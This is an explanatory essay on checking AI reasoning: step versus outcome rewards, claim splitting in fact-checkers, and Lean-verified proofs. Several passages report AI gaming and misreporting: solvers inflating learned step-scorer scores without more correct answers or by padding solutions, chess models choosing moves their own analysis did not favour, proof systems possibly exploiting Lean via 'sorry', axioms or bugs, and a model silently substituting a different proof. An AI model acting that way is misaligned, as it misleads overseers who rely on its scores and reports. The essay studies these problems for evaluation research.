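Rewarding only fully valid solutions gives the solver the right goal but makes learning slow. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.6% of 100-step solutions are fully valid. A small improvement in per-step accuracy then raises the expected reward about 0.6% as much as it raises the expected number of correct steps, so the solver gets little signal to learn from. Emadi suggests first rewarding the average correctness of the steps, then gradually shifting to rewarding only fully valid solutions as the solver improves.

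To judge a finished solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied together each step's probability of being correct. The product estimates the chance that all the steps are right, so there is no need to start with the average.

### How many fewer examples?

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) predicts that a judge trained on final-answer labels needs about n/ln n times as many examples as one trained on step labels to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of steps in each solution. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100 steps.

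The prediction holds only if chains of reasoning are non-redundant, meaning that two solvers can produce the same final answers while reasoning differently at some step. In the drug-dose example, one solver might miscount the hours and then cancel the mistake. If solvers with the same answers always reasoned alike, step labels would bring at most a constant-factor saving. Guo expects almost all practical models to meet the condition and recommends testing it by training two copies of a model from different random starting points and comparing their intermediate steps.

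The empirical test used MATH solutions that averaged about 14 steps. To train a judge with a 15% error rate, outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as step supervision. The formula predicts 5.4 times as many, or 4.1 after adjusting for wrong step labels. The thesis describes the figure of 6.7 as a measurement in one place, but the reported experiments give only 4.8.

This supports a moderate advantage for step labels at that length, but one ratio can't show how the advantage grows. The theory is also less certain than its exact formula makes it look. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit on the error with outcome labels. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, these limits differ by a factor of only about 1.4, so they don't by themselves imply a ratio of 6.7.

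If the ratio is right, it fits Jia and colleagues' result, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n and so is within a polynomial factor. It is much smaller than the exponential gap Emadi describes.

Step labels can take more work even when they reduce the number of examples needed. A 20-step solution needs up to 20 step labels, so even with 6.7 times fewer solutions, labellers may have to give three times as many verdicts. For 100-step solutions, they may have to give 4.6 times as many. Stopping at the first error reduces the work. But where a program can check final answers with almost no effort, step labels need some other benefit to justify the extra work.

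### Better answers with worse reasoning

Developers often estimate step labels from outcomes instead of collecting them from people. A program has the model continue many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Developers can then reward each step based on the chance of success after it, or on how much the step changed that chance.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success after it can give very different results from rewarding the change in that chance. Suppose a solver starts with a 50% chance of success. In one solution, the chance after each of three steps is 90%, 90% and 0%, because the final answer is wrong. In another, it is 30%, 30% and 100%, because the answer is right. Adding up the chances gives 1.8 for the wrong solution and 1.6 for the right one, while adding up the changes gives −0.5 and +0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step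 for how much better it is than the solver's average step leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, but rewarding the chance of success itself can fail.

But even the better rule rewards steps for helping to reach the right answer, and invalid steps can do that too. The false count of 78 hours in the drug-dose example would have earned credit if most continuations had led to 50 mg. Fan and colleagues report that, of two judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench and the one trained on estimates from continuations scored 28.9. Other differences between the training sets may explain part of this gap.

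Rewarding only the outcome can also make a solver's written reasoning worse. In the chess experiments in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models learned to analyse several candidate moves in a fixed format and then choose one. For each candidate, the model writes claims about, for example, whether the move captures a piece, how play would continue and how likely the player is to win. A program can check these claims against the rules and a strong chess engine.

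After this format training, Kim and colleagues rewarded some models only for the move they chose, and others for correct claims as well. They call the second method verifiable process supervision. They repeated the experiment with a small model on grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the arithmetic.

| Task and model | Measure | Format training only | Outcome rewards | Outcome and claim rewards |
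|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Finds the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Chooses the move it rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Finds the best move | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chooses the move it rated highest | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Right answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
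| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Correct arithmetic claims | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Answer agrees with its reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

When trained with outcome rewards alone, the Llama-based model became much better at finding the best move, but more than two thirds of the time it chose a move that its own analysis had not rated highest. Its average error in estimating the chance of winning more than doubled. In mathematics, only the agreement between reasoning and answer fell. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the arithmetic also got worse, but their results show that it improved slightly.

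The claim rewards repaired the reasoning but barely changed the number of right moves or answers. They would therefore be very useful to someone who wants to learn from the analysis or check it, but almost useless to someone who only wants a good chess move.

Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewarded claims much like those the researchers then measured. In a separate comparison, three AI judges rated the reasoning of models that were about equally accurate. The models trained with claim rewards scored 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5, while those trained on outcomes alone scored 2.6 and 2.3. But the outcome-trained models had not had the format training, and its absence may have affected their scores for clarity and completeness.

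### Better judges from outcomes alone

Outcome training had a very different effect when Fan and colleagues applied it to a judge instead of a solver. Their method, TIPS, gives the judge a problem and a finished solution. The judge reasons about the solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward only if that prediction is correct, and training then reinforces the whole response, including the step labels.

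Training this way on just 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first false step in a solution, from 60.3 to 85.2. A second version of the model rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Neither version received any labels marking false steps.

This is probably because checking the steps helps a judge predict whether the answer is right. A chess model can pick a good move and write an unrelated analysis, but a judge that misses a false step will often give the wrong verdict. Outcome rewards improve reasoning only to the extent that the outcome depends on it.

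Fan and colleagues express this as a lower limit on how much information the judge's reasoning contains about the correctness of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − S.

Here U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts to reason, and E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate. S is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone revealed which steps were correct.

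Suppose half of the solutions have a right answer and the judge can't guess which before it reasons, so U is 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, E is 0.47 bits. If every flawed solution has a wrong answer and every sound one has a right answer, S is 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But if a quarter of the flawed solutions reach the right answer, S is 0.54 bits and the reasoning is no longer guaranteed to contain any information about the steps. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, that share was 22%, so the guaranteed minimum would be close to zero.

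The judge may still learn to check steps when the formula guarantees nothing, but it will probably improve less where steps and outcomes are only loosely connected. Results for agents fit this. On a test of finding the first error in an agent's work, the better of the two 4-billion-parameter judges improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger judge got slightly worse on one of the four kinds of task. Fan and colleagues add that the method should also work less well when the judge can guess the outcome from superficial clues, when training fails to improve its verdicts, or when the model is too weak to reason step by step.

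### Solvers that game the scorer

A good step-scorer can reward a solver throughout its work instead of only at the end, but the solver may learn to raise its scores without getting more answers right. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, solvers trained directly on the combined scores of a learned step-scorer got steadily higher scores, while the share of answers that a program confirmed as right stayed flat.

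A solver can raise its score by using patterns that the scorer rewards but that don't make a solution more correct. The scorers are also least reliable on harder problems, where solvers most need help. On MATH problems, the scores matched the correctness of the answers reasonably well, but on harder collections, many correct solutions got low scores. A solver trained to get high scores would have learned to avoid those solutions.

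Outcome rewards are harder to game but can leave a solver with nothing to learn from. A popular training method has the solver write several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, none is above average and none is reinforced. When the solver gets a problem right 1% of the time, all the solutions fail in 92% of groups of eight. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model got no reward on 79.2% of the problems in one hard collection, and still got none on 77.5% after a full round of training.

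Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, combines rewards for final answers with rewards for steps. When some solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, the reward depends only on the final answers. When all are wrong, a learned scorer rates the steps, and training reinforces a step if the sum of its score and the scores of later steps is above the group's average. They report that VeriGate raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one, with less gaming of the scorer.

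Comparing scores within a group cancels out any trick that raises all the scores for a problem equally, but other tricks may still work. The scores of later steps count towards earlier ones, so ten steps that score 0.8 each give the first step more credit than five that score 0.9 each. A solver might benefit from padding a wrong solution with harmless steps.

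## Does splitting a text into single claims make fact-checking more accurate?

A mathematical solution often comes in numbered steps. A biography, a news summary or a research report doesn't, so anyone who wants to check its claims one at a time first has to find them. Automatic fact-checkers usually work in five stages:

1. They extract the statements that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions and advice.
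2. They restore the context each statement needs, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. They search for evidence about each claim, on the web or in a fixed set of documents.
4. They judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. They combine the verdicts into a score or a single verdict on the text.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an influential early version. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each of them against a source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

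FActScore = supported facts / all extracted facts.

The score depends on how the model splits the text. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" pairs the physics prize with the wrong year. Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

| Split | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence (false) | 0% |
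| Two claims | Born in Warsaw in 1867 (true); won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 (false) | 50% |
| Four claims | Born in Warsaw (true); born in 1867 (true); won the Nobel Prize in Physics (true); won a Nobel Prize in 1911 (true) | 100% |

The error lies in the combination of prize and year, and the finest split separates the two.

A writer can also raise a text's score by padding it, much as a solver can pad a solution with harmless steps. If the source supports six of a text's ten claims, the score is 60%. Adding ten true but trivial claims raises it to 80%, even though all four errors remain.

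### What makes a good claim

Different methods extract very different numbers of claims from the same text. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extraction methods, including their own Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. One method produced 7,420 claims and another 27,717.

There is no natural place to stop splitting. A sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags contains a claim about each state, but each of those contains smaller claims, down to "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson therefore don't ask whether claims are as small as possible. They use three other criteria:

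- Entailment: if the text is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- Coverage: the claims should include the text's checkable information and leave out the rest. From a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, a good extractor keeps the two numbers and drops "iconic".
- Sufficient context: a claim should contain enough context that adding more wouldn't change the verdict.

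Coverage in this sense measures only how much of the text the list of claims captures. A list can capture everything in a badly argued report and still not support the report's conclusion.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims the text entails | Checkable details captured | Claims that missing context didn't harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
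| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims followed from the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable details. DnD captured the most details, but about 3,000 of its claims didn't follow from the text.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply by eye. For example, a sentence might say that on a podcast about electric vehicles, the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might write "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete but omits the electric vehicle context. A fact-checker could then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right.

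Metropolitansky and Larson test whether claims are missing important context by writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. With every method, the verdicts disagreed for roughly one claim in eight. Some of these disagreements may arise because the two versions lead to different search queries. The verdicts can also match when the version with less context has been misread. For example, a page about a man who designs buildings might support "Miller has been described as an architect", when the text meant the architect of an immigration policy.

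Claimify also looks for sentences with more than one reading. If a text credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies, it may mean both advances at each company or one at each. When the context doesn't show which reading is meant, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, which avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves the sentence unchecked. This happened with up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model.

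Splitting can also lose names and numbers. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) counted how many names, places, dates and quantities survived when four models split sentences. The models kept at least 99% from Wikipedia sentences but only 82% to 95% from news items. The count relied on wording, so some rephrased details were counted as lost. When the models tried again with a list of the problems, Gemini Flash's figure for news rose from 84% to almost 100%, but Gemma-3-12b's fell from 95% to 90%.

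### When splitting helps

Splitting a text into good claims doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. In tests of MiniCheck, a fact-checking model from 2024, splitting claims brought no clear gain and took two to four times as much computation. Other researchers did find gains. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the results conflict because they depend on the evidence each part receives and on whether the verdicts on the parts are right.

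To test this, they took 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators judged each smaller claim and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then classified each rumour that could be verified as true or false. The F1 score in the table averages the model's performance on true and false rumours, and would be 1 if every verdict were right.

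| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

The best result is 0.0625 above the score for the whole rumour. But to get it, the model was given evidence that people had chosen for each part, along with the correct verdict on that part, and a working fact-checker has neither. With the chosen evidence alone, the model did slightly worse than when given the whole rumour, perhaps because the short excerpts lacked context that the full articles provide.

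When Qwen3-14B judged the parts itself, the final score was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with shared evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. The large gap between the two scores suggests that separate evidence limits the damage from wrong verdicts on the parts.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a model should call a part unverified when it is unsure, because a wrong verdict does more harm than abstaining. Their scores give this little support. A simpler model that abstained on 35% of the parts led to scores of 0.584 with separate evidence and 0.442 with shared evidence, almost the same as those from Qwen3-14B, which abstained on 16%. The simpler model also recognised only 4% of the false parts, while Qwen3-14B recognised 31%.

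Splitting clearly hurt performance on another dataset, MMM-Fact, where each claim comes with six to ten sources. When Qwen3-14B received the parts of each claim without a verdict or evidence for each part, its F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting made no significant difference on a set of COVID-19 claims with one source each.

Mistakes on the parts also add up, even for short claims. The rumours had about three parts each. If a model judges each part correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three parts right only 51% of the time.

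Splitting can also draw attention to the wrong questions. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about quantities and dates, such as one that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned about each claim ten times, and a second model picked the best attempt. Splitting each claim into yes-or-no questions beforehand lowered the F1 score from 53.2 to 51.8 out of 100. When a majority vote decided the verdict instead, splitting raised the score only from 46.2 to 46.4.

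The loss came mainly from claims with conflicting evidence, where the score fell from 40.3 to 35.2. Chungkham and colleagues found that some of the questions were about side issues and led the model away from the point. They also think ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, so splitting would add little.

A newer approach keeps most sentences whole. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the people, things and dates in a sentence and mark which of them the sentence connects. If these connections form separate groups, or if two items are more than three links apart, the program checks each connection individually. Otherwise it checks the whole sentence at once. When the evidence doesn't settle some of the connections, the program writes a new claim about them and searches again.

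In a test with GPT-4o-mini that checked the connections in every sentence, checking with a single search caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of search results lowered this to 11%, but adding a second search on the unsettled parts raised it to 52%. The second search also raised false rejections of supported sentences from 5% to 11%. This fits Akhter and colleagues' explanation, since a smaller claim is most useful when searching for it finds evidence that searching for the whole sentence didn't.

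Which sentences the program split mattered less. In a separate test that sent 37% of sentences to the finer check, choosing them by their connections gave an average accuracy of 66.1% across supported and unsupported sentences, while choosing them at random, by length or by number of items gave 65.1% to 65.7%. Extra checking did little for simple sentences, so skipping it there saves work. Wang and colleagues' program needed 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

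On 2,468 sentences that both programs covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported sentences, scoring 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck was better at telling false sentences from those that the evidence didn't settle. Splitting everything, as VeriScore does, therefore took extra calls without clearly improving accuracy.

### Reports with hundreds of claims

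AI research agents search the web and write long reports on technical questions. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that such a report may contain hundreds of claims and that checking a single one can take hours. At an hour each, 200 claims would take one expert five working weeks. Comparing each claim with its cited source is quicker, but it misses claims without a citation, and the source may be outdated or disputed.

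Even experts miss many errors when they judge individual claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists and had AI agents write reports on the specialists' own research questions. Each specialist chose the three reports, out of six, that they felt most confident about and judged 40 claims from each. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among those to be judged. They had made most of these false by altering a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

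The specialists' 60.8% accuracy mainly measures how many planted errors they caught. The test set contains 143 hidden claims, 120 of them altered, and the specialists judged 87 correctly. They therefore caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, depending on how they judged the 23 true claims. Rejecting all 143 would have scored 84%, but the specialists had good reason to expect most claims to be right, because only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. Their accuracy on an ordinary report could be higher or lower than 60.8%.

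Since a single round of expert labels would have put many errors into a benchmark, Huang and colleagues let its answers change. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI fact-checker judges each claim and gives its evidence.
2. Where it disagrees with the benchmark's current answer, it proposes a change.
3. A specialist compares the new argument with the old one and accepts the change if the new one is stronger.
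4. The researchers score the fact-checker against the revised answers.

They ran three rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

In the first of these rounds, the specialists were right on 61% of the hidden claims before seeing the AI's evidence and 80% after, while the AI alone was right on about 73%. The specialists changed their minds 80% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them, and kept their answer 83% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. As with the objections in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, people could often settle a specific dispute even if they hadn't found the error themselves.

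Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The first labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time on the test set. Later rounds were shorter because the experts looked only at disputed claims, and the number they had to check fell from 621 to 182.

The procedure can't correct an error that no fact-checker challenges. In the first audit round, the specialist and the AI were both wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these errors. Huang and colleagues also worry that the answers could come to reflect the habits of the fact-checkers that propose the changes. They plan to have experts review the benchmark again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

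Huang and colleagues' benchmark judges each sentence whole, in the context of the full report, and counts it as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported. They chose not to split sentences because imperfect splitting introduces errors. Their fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the report, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each one. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the benchmark on 83.4% of the test claims. Four older fact-checkers, built mainly for short factual claims, agreed on 52.5% to 58.5%.

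The older programs wrongly rejected many supported claims. SAFE confirmed only 41% of them and VeriScore 37%. Both programs look for support in short search excerpts, but a claim in a research report often depends on evidence from several parts of a document. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the need to read whole documents than for or against splitting.

Thorough checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

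### True statements in a misleading order

A score that counts supported claims ignores the order in which they appear. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) shows how a text can therefore score well and still mislead. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A reordered version puts the outing first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence and shifts the blame to Amy, even though each event really happened.

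The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each with several reordered versions. To make these, a language model breaks a summary into events, a program shuffles them, and the model writes a new text in which the events happen in the shuffled order. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events change order. The easiest versions reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs. The hardest reverse only 5% to 15%, which for a summary with ten events means three to six of the 45 pairs. People checked a sample and found that almost all the new texts kept the original events but changed the meaning.

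Zheng and colleagues measured how often a detector gives an accurate summary a higher score than a reordered one. A detector that scored at random would do so 50% of the time.

| Detector | What it judges | Accurate summary scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Atomic facts and their order | 65.3% |

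FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini to check the facts, was no better than guessing at detecting the lies. The same model detected far more of them when it read the whole text.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts, because the order of descriptions doesn't matter. It then puts the confirmed events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text, and compares the two. The score is

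a × E × O + (1 − a) × D,

where a is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 100%, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 80%.

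Checking the order improved accuracy by almost 15 percentage points over FActScore, but by only one point over a single reading of the whole text. At the hardest level, DoveScore scored 57.9%, slightly below the 59.2% of the best whole-text judge. Zheng and colleagues tested only small or older models, and a current model might detect far more of these lies by reading the whole text.

A text can also imply relations other than order. The four claims about Curie are true in any order, but they no longer show which prize came in which year. A text might report that a company dismissed its safety director and that one of its aircraft crashed a month later, leaving readers to infer a causal link. A checker can look for evidence of the implied statement if it is added to the list of claims, but someone has to read the whole text to notice the implication.

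### True statements without the caveats

Leaving something out can mislead just as much. Suppose a report correctly says that a new drug halved the risk of stroke in a large trial and that regulators approved it in March, but omits the trial's finding that the drug doubled the risk of serious bleeding. The report gets a FActScore of 100%, because the score covers only the claims in the text. It would have scored lower if it had mentioned the bleeding but got the figure wrong.

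In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in discussions between AI agents. They took moral dilemmas from an online forum and public issues from news articles, and split the background of each into atomic facts. Each agent received some of the facts and a side to argue. After each of three rounds, the researchers recorded which facts still appeared in any agent's answer. GPT-5 then judged whether those facts alone would give a misleading picture.

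| After round | Moral dilemmas: misleading | News issues: misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

The surviving facts came from the original background, so checking each one against it would find no errors. The agents tended to keep general statements and lose specific details, which often include the conditions that limit a claim. In another test, Wan and colleagues used less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a discussion, the agents jointly misjudged 19.2% of them.

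These results come from debates, in which agents respond to one another and defend sides, so a research report may lose fewer caveats. The misleading rates also depend on GPT-5's ratings, and a stricter or more lenient judge could give different figures. But the rise from round to round is large, and the same judge assessed every round. Some loss seems likely whenever an AI system condenses material repeatedly.

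A checker can find omissions in a summary by extracting claims from the source instead of the summary and asking which of them the summary should have kept. This requires a judgement about which facts matter. When Wan and colleagues asked three people whether particular facts were essential to an issue, their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 on which side an agent had taken.

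An opponent can point out some of what an argument leaves out. In Ought's film-review experiment, a second reader added quotations that undermined the first reader's argument, so the judges saw some of what the first reader had omitted. For a research report, the opponent would have to search the wider literature, because no single source contains everything the report should have mentioned.

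## What does a machine-checked proof say about the written argument?

A fact-checker can confirm every claim in a report and still miss a caveat that the report left out. In mathematics, a proof assistant catches this kind of omission. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and it rejects a proof if a step is missing or wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, translates a proof down to the axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows.

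A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem, the definitions behind it and a proof. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it, but still has to read the statement and its definitions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

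The final claim can then be much easier to verify than the written steps. In August 2026, Quartz reported that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems, with a 249-page manuscript and a complete Lean proof of every result. A referee without Lean would have to follow the whole manuscript, but a reader who knows Lean needs to check only the formal statements and the definitions they use. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in a formal statement causes no visible failure, because Lean still accepts the proof of a theorem that is true but not the one intended.

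### Does the code state the right theorem?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists questions for judging such code. The first is statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement means the same thing as the claim it stands for.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

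Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so someone trying to prove the theorem would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version covered only n divisible by 4. Fermat's methods settle that case, so Lean would accept a fairly short proof, and nothing in its output would show that most of the theorem was missing.

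OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 contains many mismatches between paper and code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised to add more. The counts differ slightly:

| Source | Papers | Share with Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Eigner and colleagues | 719 | About 42% of main results |
| Buzzard | 722 | About 45% of papers have some Lean code |

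TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* also puts the number of papers at 722. The two percentages measure different things because a paper can come with some Lean code that doesn't cover its main result.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Some of that code proves only intermediate results. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal versions were complete.

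One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in all cases. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. The argument for the conjecture still needs an ordinary referee, though someone who sees the code listed beside the paper could easily assume that Lean has checked it.

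That matters because the written proofs contain errors. A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches, led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code.

### Does the code compile, and has it cheated?

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can check all of it without finding an error. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code, his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on that.

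Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. In Lean, "sorry" marks a step the author left unproved. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom might be the claim in question. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. Eigner and colleagues count a Lean result as a proof only if it uses no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

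The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI proofs in the malicious group. This makes sense even if an AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code may learn to exploit weaknesses in Lean. The manual recommends rechecking such proofs independently with a tool called comparator.

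Lean itself has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a false statement pass the check. Buzzard thinks Lean code is significant evidence but doesn't settle the matter. He says nobody has yet worked through all the questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's release, although he has no reason to expect failures.

### How much there is to read

Reading only the statement saves a lot of work when the statement is short. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines, and Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines every term in it. Experts have checked Mathlib carefully, so a reader can rely on its definitions. For theorems about more specialised objects, someone has to define those objects first.

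| Theorem | Code a person must read to know what it says |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A couple of lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic objects. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter to the statement. Checking those lines at one per minute would take one person more than two working weeks. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

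According to Buzzard, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a proof rules out only a list that is missing groups. If a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and the system could still prove it.

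Even a careful definition involves a choice. In an online discussion among Lean users, Chow (2025) pointed out that one can define a group in Lean, in set theory or in type theory, but that it is much less clear whether a formal version captures everything mathematicians mean.

Relying on AI systems to check that formal statements match the written ones has not always worked. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into around 500,000 lines of Lean code. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the code matched the books. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts that Lean users soon found serious problems. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalised, but a user who examined these formalisations could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the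 results proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those that Mathlib already contained. All of the code had compiled despite these problems, though newer models may do better.

### When a wrong proof becomes a right one

A faithful formal statement with a valid proof shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is right, and this is the main point of Bastounis and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a false proof of a true statement and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that

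p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declared both factors non-negative. Anyone can refute this by trying x = 0, where p is 1 but the product is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1.

The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 in this range, so the statement is true. The model found this factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that Lean had confirmed the original argument, when the model had replaced it.

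A model can also change a correct argument when it translates a proof into Lean. In another test, the written proof showed that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers. It first changed coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A could be non-zero, then added up their squares. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the new diagonal entries are 2 + √5 and 2 − √5, and their squares add up to 18. The model's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of the original entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 9, which also gives 18. Both proofs are valid, but the Lean proof doesn't check the written one because it uses a different argument.

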